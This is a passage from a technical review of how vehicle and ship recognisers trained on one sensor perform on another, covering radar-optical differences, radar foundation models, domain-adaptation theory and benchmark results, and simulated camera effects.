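A camera places each point by its direction, while a radar places it by its distance. If both view a tank on level ground from 35 degrees off nadir, the top of the tank, 2.4 metres up, appears in the photograph 1.7 metres farther from the sensor than its base, and in the radar image 3.4 metres nearer. The two positions are 5.1 metres apart, most of the length of a tank, even if both sensors fly on the same aircraft and the images line up perfectly at ground level. For a building 10 metres tall, the gap is 21 metres.

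Pixel values also differ between optical and radar images. Radar records no colour and adds speckle, and a car's bonnet that is bright in a photograph may be dark in radar because it reflects the microwaves away. Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, notes that radar pixel values often span four or five orders of magnitude, and that a radar image, unlike an aerial photograph, cannot be rotated to make an extra training example. Rotating it would point the shadows in a direction the radar could not have produced.

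### Optical networks applied to radar without retraining

Published scores for an optical recogniser that runs on radar images with no radar training are hard to find, probably because few researchers expect a useful result. The closest are from the ship study, in which Awais and colleagues froze Prithvi and Scale-MAE, both pretrained only on optical images, and trained just the small classifier on radar. On FUSAR-Ship the two scored 47.2 and 50.9 percent, well above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing but far below the SARDet-100K network's 73.4 percent. On the coarser OpenSARShip images they scored 36.0 and 38.7 percent.

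Optical features evidently transfer a little, perhaps because a long bright shape on a dark background looks like a ship in both optical and radar images. The comparison favors the radar-trained network, though, because it had already learned during pre-training to find ships in images from Sentinel-1 and Gaofen-3, the two satellites used in the test.

### Optical designs trained on radar

A network designed for optical images can be trained on radar images without reusing its optical weights. Kreucher trained more than 30 such designs, including versions of ResNet and DenseNet, to classify ten types of military vehicle. The training set was 806 radar images simulated from computer models of the vehicles at elevations of 14 to 16 degrees, and the test set was 539 real MSTAR images at 17 degrees. Kreucher ran each combination 100 times and averaged the results, which is more runs than most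 studies use. Kreucher describes each run as a full training, which suggests that the networks did not start from optical weights.

Performance depended heavily on how the pixels were prepared. Optical networks normally rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1. If the brightest corner of a tank has a value of 10,000 and the hull has 50, rescaling turns the hull into 0.005, almost the same as the ground. The method that worked best kept only the 400 brightest of the 16,384 pixels, sorted them into six levels and set the rest to zero. With this preparation, many optical designs did fairly well, though networks designed for radar generally did better.

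Part of the gain may come from removing the background. Liu and colleagues note that simulated images differ from real ones in their background as well as in the vehicle's echoes. Keeping 2.4 percent of the pixels removes most of the grass, so the network has little simulated background to learn from. The same step could help when one real radar replaces another, since that usually changes the background too, but Kreucher's test involved no second radar.

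### Optical weights as a starting point

Most radar researchers fine-tune a network trained on photographs, which still requires labelled radar images. According to *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025), they do this partly because of the cost of commercial high-resolution radar images, and the initial training may use everyday photographs, optical ship images from Google Earth or MSTAR's radar images of tanks.

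*SpaceNet 6* (2020) reports the clearest gain. Its task was to outline buildings in radar images, using a dataset that covers 120 square kilometres and includes more than 48,000 building outlines. Networks trained only on radar images reached an F1 of 0.135, while networks trained first on optical images and then on radar reached 0.21. The second score is about 56% higher, but it only roughly matches TernausNet's score on the most tilted optical views of Atlanta.

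The gains shrink when labelled radar images are plentiful. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SARDet-100K*, merged ten radar collections into one of 116,598 images and trained a Faster R-CNN detector on it. With a feature extractor pretrained on everyday photographs, the detector scored an mAP of 49.0. Then training the whole detector on optical aerial images before the radar images raised this to 50.2. Feeding the network a filtered copy of each image alongside the original raised it to 51.1. Li and colleagues did not train a detector from scratch, so the benefit of pretraining on everyday photographs remains unmeasured.

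The filter raised the correlation between the pixel statistics of photographs and radar images from 0.394 to 0.996, but without the aerial stage it improved the detector by only 0.2 points. Two sets of images can have almost identical pixel statistics and still show objects in ways that a network has to learn separately.

The SARDet-100K results also give little evidence of how well models transfer to a new radar. The dataset's images come from at least seven satellites as well as aircraft, at resolutions from 0.1 to 25 metres, but Li and colleagues split each of its ten collections into training and test parts, so every radar in the test had also contributed training images.

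### Aligned optical and radar pairs

SpaceNet 6 includes optical and radar images of the same ground. With such pairs, people can label the optical image, which is easier to read, and transfer the labels to the radar image, as long as they allow for the displacement of tall objects. A detector can also use both images at once. *M4-SAR* (2025) provides a dataset of such pairs and a detector that filters both images to make them more alike before combining them, much as Li and colleagues filtered their radar images. *M4-SAR* describes combining optical and radar images for detection as relatively unexplored.

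A detector that needs both optical and radar images loses radar's main advantage, which is that it works through cloud and in darkness. The SpaceNet 6 baseline is better suited to those conditions because it learned from optical images but needed only radar in use. Paired images also work best for objects that don't move. A ship travelling at 10 knots moves about 18 kilometres in an hour, so images from two satellites that pass an hour apart can't be matched ship by ship. Pairing images of vehicles would require either parked vehicles or one aircraft carrying both sensors.

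### Radar foundation models

A foundation model is a network pre-trained on a very large collection of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Radar versions have become more common since 2025, and several are still trained on photographs first. *SARMAE* (2025) starts from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and then trains on radar images. *SAMBA* (2026) was also pre-trained on ImageNet first, then on unlabelled radar images. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) was pre-trained on about 320,000 unlabelled radar images from several sensors, about a fifth of which (68,091) came from ATRNet-STAR.

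These models do very well on tests within one collection. *SARMAE* reports that its model scored 92.9 percent on FUSAR-Ship, compared with 58.4 for ResNet-50, and 99.6 percent on MSTAR, compared with 89.9. *Enhancing SAR Object Detection with Self-Supervised Pre-training on Masked Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports a smaller gain in detection, 1.3 points on SARDet-100K, from the kind of hidden-patch pre-training that SARATR-X used. None of these tests involves a change of radar between training and testing, so the results show better use of images from a familiar radar.

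Pre-training on radar images did not help when researchers changed the radar. In the ship study, SARDet-100K and SAR-JEPA were the two best networks within each collection. When the classifiers moved from FUSAR-Ship to OpenSARShip, both did worse than Prithvi, which had learned from optical images. In the other direction, every network scored at or below chance. SSL4EO had trained on Sentinel-1 images, yet it scored 38.2 percent on Sentinel-1 ships. This evidence is limited because the networks were frozen, so their features could not adapt, and because the class mixture distorts every transfer score. The study is still the most direct test available, and it does not support the idea that radar pre-training closes the gap between satellites. The earlier comparison of SARATR-X with HiViT was more favourable, but it changed only the band and polarisation of one radar.

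### Military vehicles

There is much less evidence for military vehicles than for ships. Liu and colleagues found fewer than 200,000 usable target images in public radar collections, most of them from ship detection. In SARDet-100K, the one source collection devoted to vehicles supplies 12,013 of the 245,653 labelled objects, about 5 percent. SARDet-100K also has a class called "tank", but its examples come from satellite images that otherwise show bridges, harbours, ships and aircraft, so they are almost certainly storage tanks.

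Liu and colleagues say that the satellite images in the large detection collections are mostly coarser than 1 metre, which makes vehicles hard to detect and classify. A tank 7 metres long spans fewer than five cells at FUSAR-Ship's 1.5 metres and less than one at OpenSARShip's 20 metres. Images sharp enough to separate tankers from cargo ships would therefore give a classifier little chance of telling a T-62 from a T-72, whatever it was trained on. Vehicles are also harder to label, because foreign tanks do not broadcast their type as ships do.

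Airborne radars have enough resolution to tell vehicle types apart, but their public tests either change the radar and merge all vehicles into one class, as Yang and colleagues did, or distinguish military types using a single radar, as MSTAR and FAST-Vehicle do. A collection that the British company QinetiQ made in 2004 could fill the gap. It has 4,006 X-band images of nine vehicle types at 0.3 metres, the same band and resolution as MSTAR, with less tidy backgrounds. If the two collections share some vehicle types, training on one and testing on the other would show how much a new radar and a new place together reduce accuracy at a fixed resolution. Liu and colleagues do not list the QinetiQ collection as openly available.

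## Trials of domain adaptation

A unit that receives a new radar or camera can record thousands of images in its first few flights, but labelling them takes time, and an analyst may not know the right label for a foreign military vehicle. Unsupervised domain adaptation methods train a recogniser on labelled images from the old condition and unlabelled images from the new one. They can correct only the mismatch between the two conditions, because they cannot recover detail that the new sensor does not record.

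### A limit on the error in a new condition

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do after a change of condition. They treated the simplest case, a choice between two classes such as tank and truck. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows, the limit is

error in the new condition ≤ error in the old condition + ½ × distance + λ

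Lambda (λ) is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single model of the kind in use can achieve. The distance measures how much the old and new images differ for that kind of model. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of such models, between how often the pair disagrees on old images and how often it disagrees on new ones, so it runs from 0 to 2.

The proof compares the trained model with the best joint model. On new images, the trained model's error is at most the joint model's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree. This disagreement rate is higher than on old images by at most half the distance. On old images, the models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Adding these up gives the limit, where λ is the sum of the joint model's errors on old and new images.

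An engineer can estimate a simpler version of the distance without labelling any objects. She marks each image only as old or new and trains a classifier to tell the two apart:

distance = 2 × (1 − error on old images − error on new images)

If this condition classifier is wrong on 20 percent of each set, the distance is 1.2. With an old-condition error of 5 percent and a λ of 10 percent, the limit is 75 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin and so guarantees nothing useful. Alignment means training the network to change its features, the numbers it computes from an image, so that the condition classifier makes more errors. If the classifier were then wrong on 45 percent of each set, the distance would be 0.2 and the limit 25 percent.

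### Why alignment can fail

The calculation assumes that λ stays small. Suppose a thermal recogniser can use only a vehicle's brightness. Thin-skinned trucks are bright in the afternoon and dark before dawn, while heavily armoured tanks are the reverse. If half the vehicles are trucks, the mix of bright and dark vehicles is the same at both times, so the distance is zero and alignment changes nothing. But a model that is perfect in the afternoon gets every vehicle wrong before dawn. No rule based on brightness alone has a combined error below 100 percent across the two times, so λ is 1. A model trained on labelled pre-dawn images would be perfect before dawn, so the whole loss comes from a mismatch that alignment cannot correct.

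Information loss also raises λ, because no joint model can make fewer errors in the new condition than the best model for that condition alone. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume λ is small and warns against ignoring λ.

Alignment can even make λ larger. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier measurement in which the best joint error was much higher on features aligned by a standard method than on those of an ordinary pre-trained network. This can happen when the old and new images contain different mixes of objects. If tanks make up half of the old images and a tenth of the new ones, and the features match perfectly, a model that is right about every old image will call half of the new vehicles tanks, so at least 40 percent of its answers on new images will be wrong.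 Real collections differ this much, as the counts of tankers and fishing boats in the two radar ship collections showed.

### How the main methods work

The simplest methods match feature statistics. During training, the software passes a batch of old images and a batch of new ones through the network, averages each feature over each batch, and adds the squared difference between the averages to the training loss. Fuller versions also match how the features vary together. Because the calculation compares whole batches, it does not ensure that tanks are matched with tanks.

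Adversarial training adds a condition classifier, which learns to identify the sensor from the network's features. The rest of the network learns to recognise objects while making that classifier fail. A detector can align features this way for the whole image, for each proposed object or for both. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, tried all three on a common test that adapts a detector from clear street scenes to the same scenes with simulated fog. Average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 rose from 51.9 to between 54.3 and 55.8. On sonar images from a different river, whole-image alignment lowered it from 65.8 to 65.2, while using both raised it to 66.9. They also warn that alignment can make training unstable.

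Image translation, described in the section on thermal images, redraws old images in the style of the new sensor, changing the pixels instead of the features. In tests by Kay and colleagues, the performance of a translation-based method depended on how difficult the images were to generate.

Self-training uses the teacher and student detectors described in the section on thermal images. Kay and colleagues measured which parts of the method matter in the fog test. With a teacher fixed after its initial training, the student scored 52.9, barely above the unadapted 51.9. Using the student as its own teacher gave 53.8, and a teacher that slowly averaged the student's weights gave 63.5. The distortions applied to the student's images mattered almost as much. Flips and size changes alone gave 52.6, and adding colour changes and erased patches raised the score to 63.1.

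Removing the labelled old images from self-training lowered the score from 64.5 to 59.3. This is a problem for a military whose original images are too secret to send with the model to a forward unit. "Source-free" methods, designed for such cases, adapt the model using only new images.

Adaptation can also continue during use. Many networks rescale each feature by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, both stored during training. If a feature had an average of 2 and a deviation of 0.5 on the old camera, a value of 5 becomes 6. If the new camera gives an average of 3 and a deviation of 1, recomputing the two figures turns the same value into 2, closer to the values the later layers were trained on. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) treats normalisation of this sort as a separate family of methods. Recomputing the figures needs no labels and little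 computing, but the new figures reflect the scene as well as the camera, so after ten minutes over a desert convoy they partly describe trucks and sand.

Other versions adjust the network's weights during use so that its answers become more confident. This is dangerous because a network can already be highly confident while mostly wrong, as Simpson's missile program was. Changing the weights in flight also means that the model in use is no longer the one testers approved.

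### Removing height, angle and light from drone features

Most adaptation trials have one old condition and one new one, but a drone's height, viewing angle and lighting change all the time. Wu, Suresh and colleagues (2019), in *Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, applied adversarial training to these changes. They used three classifiers to predict, from a detector's features, the drone's height (low, medium or high), the view of the vehicles (front, side or above), and whether it was day or night. They then trained the detector to find vehicles while keeping the classifiers' predictions as uncertain as possible. Whenever a classifier's accuracy fell below about 90 percent, they trained it further so that it would not become too easy to fool.

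The table gives average precision on UAVDT, the collection of traffic videos, at an overlap threshold of 0.7.

| Test images | Ordinary detector | All three cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Low altitude | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Medium altitude | 49.7 | 56.2 |
| High altitude | 18.7 | 20.6 |
| Front view | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| Side view | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| From above | 27.1 | 28.8 |
| Day | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Night | 52.1 | 64.2 |
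| All images | 45.64 | 47.91 |

Removing one cue at a time gave only small gains in the overall score: 0.3 points for altitude, 0.5 for angle, and 1.0 for day and night. The gains were largest at night and in front views, while the daytime score barely changed and the side-view score fell slightly. High-altitude images remained the hardest. The vehicles in them may be too small to show enough detail, but UAVDT also has very few high-altitude training images.

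The method requires labelled images from every condition, so its results do not show how well adaptation works with unlabelled images. Most of the improvement also came from a stronger baseline. The UAVDT paper had reported a score of about 20 for the same type of detector, and Wu and colleagues raised it to 45.64 with a newer feature network and better settings before removing any cues. Their method then added 2.27 points, about one-eleventh of that gain.

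On VisDrone the method raised mAP from 48.41 to 52.77. Wu and colleagues tried six strengths for the adversarial part and reported the best, which they chose and scored on the same images. All six beat the ordinary detector, by 0.6 to 4.4 points, so the gain is probably real but smaller than 4.4 points. The features also carried over from UAVDT to VisDrone. With only its last layers retrained on VisDrone, the detector scored 79.5 on vehicles, against 75.3 without the removal of cues and 76.8 for a detector trained entirely on VisDrone.

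Kiefer and colleagues instead kept the camera-angle information. They gave a detector separate later layers for overhead and slanted views and used the camera's known angle to choose between them. With the same feature network, this scored 48.6 on UAVDT, slightly above the 47.9 of Wu and colleagues, whose training Kiefer and colleagues call slow and unstable. A drone's camera angle is available in flight, so there is little reason to discard it unless the training images did not cover that angle.

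### The share of the gap closed

A gain of 10 points is impressive if a fully labelled training set would have gained 12, and modest if it would have gained 50. The share of the gap closed takes this into account:

share = (adapted − unadapted) / (trained on labels − unadapted)

"Trained on labels" means the score of a model trained on labelled images from the new condition. If a model scores 40 without adaptation, 55 with adaptation and 80 when trained on labels, adaptation has closed 15 of the 40 points between the lowest and highest scores, or 37.5 percent. That 40-point gap is the mismatch, so information loss does not count against the method. The share is negative if adaptation makes the model worse, and it can exceed 100 percent because an adapted model also learns from the old labelled images.

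The table gives the measure for detectors from the thermal section and for Kay and colleagues' method, ALDI++, with a modern transformer network. Each row uses the score of its own study.

| Change of condition | Method | Unadapted | Adapted | Trained on labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to thermal, FLIR-ADAS streets | Plain teacher-student | 31.8 | 41.3 | 64.2 | 29% |
| Visible to thermal, FLIR-ADAS streets | *SS-DC* | 31.8 | 48.0 | 64.2 | 50% |
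| Visible to thermal, FLIR-Aligned streets | *SS-DC* | 37.7 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 102% |
| Visible to mid-wave infrared, US Army vehicles | *Meta-UDA* | 5.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 | 6% |
| Sonar in one river to sonar in another | ALDI++ | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 27% |
| Video game to real streets | ALDI++ | 81.7 | 81.8 | 89.8 | 1% |

The only row with military vehicles has one of the lowest shares, although its figure of 71.4 is doubtful, as noted earlier. A low share still makes sense because the detector trained on visible-light images found too few vehicles for adaptation to build on.

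The sonar test resembles a change of radar more than the street-scene tests do. Its images are grey and noisy, the fish are hard to separate from the background, and the new river's footage came from three sonar cameras. ALDI++ closed about a quarter of the gap on this test. Kay and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between the river environments, so the test does not isolate a change of sensor.

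The radar trials described earlier do not provide all three scores, so the table cannot include them.

Zhang, Xu and Agrawal (2026), in *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat*, tested four source-free methods from 2023 to 2025 on the same detector. In the fog test, the methods closed between 47 and 70 percent of the gap. When the detector moved from the Cityscapes street photographs to BDD100K, which has different scenes, weather and cameras, they closed 31, 27, 7 and minus 16 percent. The fog test adds synthetic fog to otherwise matching photographs, whereas BDD100K differs in many ways at once, as images from a newly deployed sensor probably would. The method with the negative result lowered the score from 26.2 to 21.1, a drop that a unit without labels could not have measured.

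### What happens with a fairer baseline

The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the unadapted score, which researchers have often set too low. Adaptation methods usually include general improvements that need no images from the new condition, such as stronger image distortions and averaging the model's weights over training steps. When Kay and colleagues added both to the unadapted detector in the fog test, its score rose from 51.9 to 59.1. Plain self-training scored 63.7, which is 11.8 points above the original unadapted score but 4.6 above the improved one.

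In the invented example, if the same improvements raise the unadapted score from 40 to 50 and the labelled score from 80 to 82, the adapted model stays at 55 because it already had them. The share of the gap closed by adaptation then falls from 37.5 to 16 percent.

Kay and colleagues rebuilt five earlier methods in common software with the same settings. On the shift from video-game images to real streets, a fairly trained detector without adaptation beat all five. Earlier papers had claimed that adapted detectors outperformed ones trained on labels, but none of the five beat a fairly trained one. Two of the methods had published scores 3.3 points apart on the fog test, but the researchers had used different test labels. With the same labels the order reversed, and it reversed again when Kay and colleagues rebuilt both methods with the original papers' networks. With a modern network the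 gap shrank.

Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, found much the same for image classifiers. When they switched off all adaptation in the published code of several methods, the unadapted models, which should have been identical, scored differently because some had a deeper final classifier or averaged their predictions over ten crops of each test image. Some earlier studies had also tested on the same images they used for adaptation, so Kalluri and colleagues set aside a tenth of the images for testing.

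Adaptation improved accuracy less when the network was better. On a test of adaptation from photographs to clip art, the best method improved accuracy by 20 percent relative to the unadapted model with the older ResNet-50 network, but by 7 percent with the newer Swin network. Swin scored 55.5 percent without adaptation, while the best adapted ResNet-50 scored 54.5 percent. Replacing the network is therefore worth trying before adaptation, and it requires no images from the new sensor.

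Kalluri and colleagues also removed up to three quarters of the unlabelled images and lost only about 1 percent in accuracy, so a unit would gain little from flying extra missions just to collect more of them. Ben-David and colleagues' limit gives a weaker guarantee when there are fewer unlabelled images, but current methods seem to stop benefiting from extra images long before the weaker guarantee matters.

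Adaptation also requires images from the new condition, which a unit does not have before its first flight. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) argues that published adaptation scores conflate a detector's robustness with how much it learned from those images. With a sensor that nobody has flown yet, performance depends on robustness alone.

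### The case that the gains are real

Some adaptation methods still helped in these re-evaluations. When all the detectors used the older ResNet-50, ALDI++ came within 0.4 points of the label-trained detector in the fog test and within 0.9 on sonar. From video games to real streets, it was the only method to beat the fair baseline, and it scored 5.7 points higher than the next best method. With a transformer network, the gains shrank to the 1 and 27 percent in the table because the unadapted detector was much better. Most methods that Kalluri and colleagues tested still improved on the unadapted model with newer networks. A 7 percent relative gain on Swin's 55.5 is about 4 points, which is worthwhile if unlabelled images are free.

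Newer methods may do better on harder changes. *CGSA* (2026) reports beating earlier source-free methods by nearly 15 percent on the move from Cityscapes to BDD100K, and methods that keep the old images by around 10 percent. An improvement of this size is plausible, because the four methods that Zhang and colleagues tested closed at most a third of the gap on that move. The result still needs to be checked by comparing the methods in common software, given what happened to earlier claims.

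### Choosing settings without labels

Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as the strength of alignment or the confidence at which a teacher model's prediction is used as a label. Engineers usually try several values and keep the one that works best on labelled images, but unsupervised adaptation assumes that no labelled images from the new condition are available. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined published code and found that most of it used such labels to choose models, regardless of the procedure described in the accompanying paper. When models were chosen this way, the latest methods could beat older ones by over 20 points. Musgrave and colleagues warned that choosing without labels might reduce accuracy by more than the differences between methods.

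Kay and colleagues acknowledge that every published detection study, including their own, chose its settings using labels from the new condition. The reported scores are therefore upper limits on what a unit without such labels could expect. Kay and colleagues also cite work suggesting that adaptation may bring no gain when settings are chosen without those labels.

Several substitutes for labels exist. One method trains a second model on the adapted model's answers for the new images and tests it on the old labelled ones, assuming that a good adaptation will produce answers that also work for the old images. *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) instead scores a model by how well the new images cluster in its features, and suggests that a small set of labels may be reasonable for methods that no substitute can tune. Clustering scores can mislead for military vehicles, because a model that confuses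 every T-62 with a T-72 can still place them all in one tight cluster. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) compared eight substitutes on 1,000,000 saved models, produced by ten methods with 100 settings each.

### Labelling a few hundred images instead

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of old and new labels, with a weight α on errors in the new condition and 1 − α on errors in the old. The error that training then reduces can differ from the new-condition error by at most

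(1 − α) × (½ × distance + λ)

With half the distance at 0.6 and λ at 0.1, the difference can reach 70 points if training uses only old labels, but at most 7 points if new labels carry 90 percent of the weight. Weighting a handful of new images heavily makes the model fit their peculiarities, so the best weight depends on the distance and on the number of old and new labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by labelling a random 5 percent of the new images and adding ordinary training on them to each of the four source-free methods, changing nothing else. The table gives the share of the gap closed.

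| Method | Fog, no labels | Fog, 5% labelled | BDD100K, no labels | BDD100K, 5% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | 47% | 68% | 31% | 45% |
| LPU | 54% | 70% | −16% | 41% |
| LPLD | 48% | 76% | 7% | 37% |
| DDT | 70% | 87% | 27% | 70% |

The labels helped every method on both tests and reversed the decline in the one that adaptation had made worse. In the fog test, 5 percent is about 150 images. For DDT, about 30 labelled images closed 76 percent of the gap and about 300 closed 91 percent, so the first few dozen labels helped most per image. BDD100K is more than ten times as large, so 5 percent is well over 1,000 images.

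Zhang and colleagues also tried ten methods that used the same labels in more elaborate ways, such as adjusting the teacher's confidence cut-offs or recovering objects it had missed. None consistently beat plain training on the labels, and some made results worse. One attempt to recover missed objects cut DDT's score on trains, a rare class, from 49 to 20.

The study did not include a detector trained on the 5 percent of labels without adaptation, so it is unclear how much the unlabelled images added. In the Sandia radar trial, ordinary fine-tuning on ten images did much worse than a purpose-built adaptation method, which suggests that labels alone may not be enough when there are very few.

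One person could label 150 street images in only about 11 hours, assuming half a minute per box and about nine labelled objects per image, as in Cityscapes. Military images contain fewer vehicles but need an expert to identify them, and frames from a single flight would be less useful than a random sample. If a unit can label only some images, it should keep a portion out of training, because it has no other way to tell whether adaptation has helped or harmed.

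## Trials of simulated sensor effects and sensor-aware models

A unit waiting for a new camera has no images from it, so it cannot use the adaptation methods in the last section. But it usually knows the camera's pixel size, lens, wavelengths and planned flying height. Engineers can use those figures to make old training images resemble the new camera's, to render targets from new viewpoints, or to give the model data on how each image was taken.

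### The order of simulated effects

Software that simulates a camera should apply effects in the order the camera produces them. Lens and motion blur come first, then sampling into pixels, noise, tone processing and compression.

Simulated blur has to come before sampling because the lens spreads the light before it reaches the sensor chip. *RSPDBench* (2026) checked this step against real images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which record near infrared in a broad band with 10-metre pixels and in a narrower band, inside the first, with 20-metre pixels. Blurring the 10-metre images before halving their resolution gave median correlations with the real 20-metre images of 0.993 to 0.998 on three collections, compared with 0.957 to 0.992 without the blur.

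The simulation has to add noise after both steps. A blur that averages seven neighbouring pixels, like the smear in the earlier example, reduces any noise already in the picture by a factor of about 2.6. In a real camera, the smear forms while light is still arriving, so the noise keeps its full strength.

Darkening an image causes a similar error. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a random error of about 100. In a quarter of the light it would collect 2,500, with an error of 50. Software that divides the old pixel value by four also divides the error by four, to 25, so it has to add noise of about 43 to make up the difference (25² + 43² ≈ 50²). Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, worked out this correction for both darkening and blur. It requires two numbers for each gain setting, a and b:

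noise variance = a × brightness + b

Photographing a colour chart in bursts of 100 pictures gave the values of a and b, so a unit could measure them the same way for a new camera on a bench before flying it.

Tone processing comes next because it changes how pixel values relate to light. The simplest curve Yoshimura and colleagues used raises each brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/5. With that curve, halving the brightness of a finished picture imitates a drop in light to 1/32 of its former level, but the picture keeps the noise of the brighter scene. Compression comes last because an encoder discards much of the fine grain that noise creates, so adding noise after compression would leave grain that real video rarely contains.

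### Physical effects compared with random ones

Yoshimura and colleagues trained a person detector on 18,880 images, mostly of well-lit scenes, and tested it on 2,800 images of very dark or high-contrast scenes. Strong camera shake blurred about half the test images. During training they varied brightness, colour and blur, either after the camera's processing, as is usual, or before it. The table gives average precision in percent, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

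| Where the changes were made | Simplest tone curve | Tuned tone curve | Full camera processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After processing | 20.4 | not tested | 46.8 |
| Before processing | 43.3 | 43.8 | not tested |
| Before processing, with corrected noise | 45.3 | 48.3 | not tested |

They conclude that their method doubles accuracy, which is true of the first column. But the 20.4 is a weak baseline, because they had tuned the strength of the after-processing changes for the full camera processing, not for the simple curve. The best version of their method beat ordinary augmentation with full processing by 1.5 points. The noise correction added 2 points with the simplest curve and 4.5 with the tuned one. All the images came from one sensor, so the trial tests changes in light and movement but not a change of camera.

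Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) tested a change of camera in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*. Their software applied colour fringes from the lens, blur, exposure, sensor noise and a colour shift, in that order. They trained Faster R-CNN on about 21,000 computer-generated street scenes from each of two sources and tested it on 1,480 real photographs from KITTI, a collection filmed from a car. The table gives average precision for cars, in percent, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

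| Change to the training images | Virtual KITTI | Grand Theft Auto |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.25 | 49.80 |
| Five camera effects | 62.52 | 55.85 |
| Random colour shift | 59.09 | 51.62 |
| Random noise | 56.98 | 52.01 |
| Random stretching | 56.56 | 48.94 |
| Random rotation, scaling and cropping | 55.11 | 50.11 |

The camera effects did best on both sources of training images, while some of the generic changes made the detector worse. But rendered images have no camera flaws, so adding simulated ones is likely to help more than it does with real photographs. When Carlson and colleagues trained on 2,975 real photographs from Cityscapes instead, the camera effects raised the score on KITTI from 62.69 to 64.93, and the best generic method raised it to 63.74. A detector trained on the same number of KITTI photographs scored 79.12. The camera effects closed about 14 percent of the gap to that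 score, and the best generic method about 6 percent.

On Cityscapes, the colour shift alone raised the score by 1.45 points, whereas blur alone and exposure alone each lowered it by about half a point. Cityscapes images share a colour cast that KITTI lacks, and varying the colour stopped the detector from relying on it. An engineer who knows only that a new camera renders colour differently could get much of the benefit from varying the colour alone.

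Even these small gains may be overstated. Carlson and colleagues tried wider and wider ranges for each effect and kept the ones that gave the best detection, and they describe no test images other than the KITTI photographs. If they used those photographs to choose the ranges, they relied on labels from the new camera. *Sensor Transfer* (2018) describes a network that learns the settings for the same five effects from real images, so it also needs photographs from the new camera.

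Another approach, described in *UniISP* (2026), replaces the camera's processing with a learned processor that converts raw sensor data into images suited to both people and detectors. With the processor trained on a Sony camera, a detector scored an mAP of 32.1 on low-light photographs from a Nikon, 2.1 points below a baseline trained on raw Nikon images. A version trained on Nikon images did better than the baseline, so the change of camera lowered the score by more than 2.1 points. The test used a real unseen camera and the loss looks modest, but the method needs raw data, which seldom reach a military recogniser.

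### A simulated satellite and the real one

Φsat-2, a small European Space Agency satellite launched in 2024, carries an eight-band camera with a GSD of 4.75 metres. Before launch, Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, trained software on simulated images to find algae, oil and sediment at sea. The simulator started from Sentinel-2 images. According to *Continuous Monitoring for Road Flooding With Satellite Onboard Computing For Navigation* (2024), it resampled the images from 10 metres to 4.75 metres by interpolation, shifted the bands slightly against one another to imitate the satellite's wobble, and applied the blur of the camera and platform.

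On the simulated images, the software separated sea from everything else with an F1 score of nearly 94 percent, and it scored 72 percent for finding patches of algae and 60 percent for sediment. After Φsat-2 launched, Szywala and colleagues ran the software on two real images. It still separated sea from land well, but it marked large areas of normal sea as anomalous and labelled most of them sediment. They judged the results by eye and gave no score, so it is unknown how much performance dropped. They then retrained the software on real Φsat-2 images and reported a substantial improvement.

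One likely cause was a difference in units. The simulated images stored reflectance, the share of sunlight that a surface sends back, on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. The real images stored radiance, the amount of light reaching the camera, as whole numbers up to 4,095. The team divided the real values by 4,095 to bring them into the right range, but that does not turn radiance into reflectance, which also depends on the sun's strength in each band. Land and sea probably remained separable because that step relied partly on ratios between bands, which cancel some errors of scale. A correct conversion might have fixed this part of the failure without retraining.

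The other suspected cause is harder to fix. Interpolating a 10-metre image to 4.75 metres adds no detail, so the software was never trained on real texture at that scale. Simulating a coarse sensor from a sharp one, as in the resolution studies, is safer.

The software itself ran correctly. Its anomaly scores on a replica of the satellite's computer differed from those on the ground by an average of 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1. A contractor could pass such a test with a recogniser that fails on every real image, so Szywala and colleagues recommend keeping it separate from tests of accuracy.

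### Rendering new viewpoints

A neural radiance field (NeRF) can show a target from a different direction, which simulated blur and noise cannot do. This network learns the colour and density at each point of a scene from overlapping photographs, and can then render the scene from new positions.

In *UAV-Sim* (2023), Maxey, Choi and colleagues from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Maryland tried this on drone images of people standing, kneeling or lying in a field. They trained the renderer on images taken from 15 metres up and used it to produce views from other heights and angles. A second renderer, trained on masks of the people, supplied the bounding boxes. They then trained the small detector YOLOv8n and tested it on real images from greater heights. The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

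| Training images | Tested at 35 m | Tested at 40 m | Tested at 45 m | Tested at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, from 15 m | 0.876 | 0.782 | 0.719 | 0.530 |
| Rendered | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.927 | 0.750 |
| Real and rendered | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.826 |

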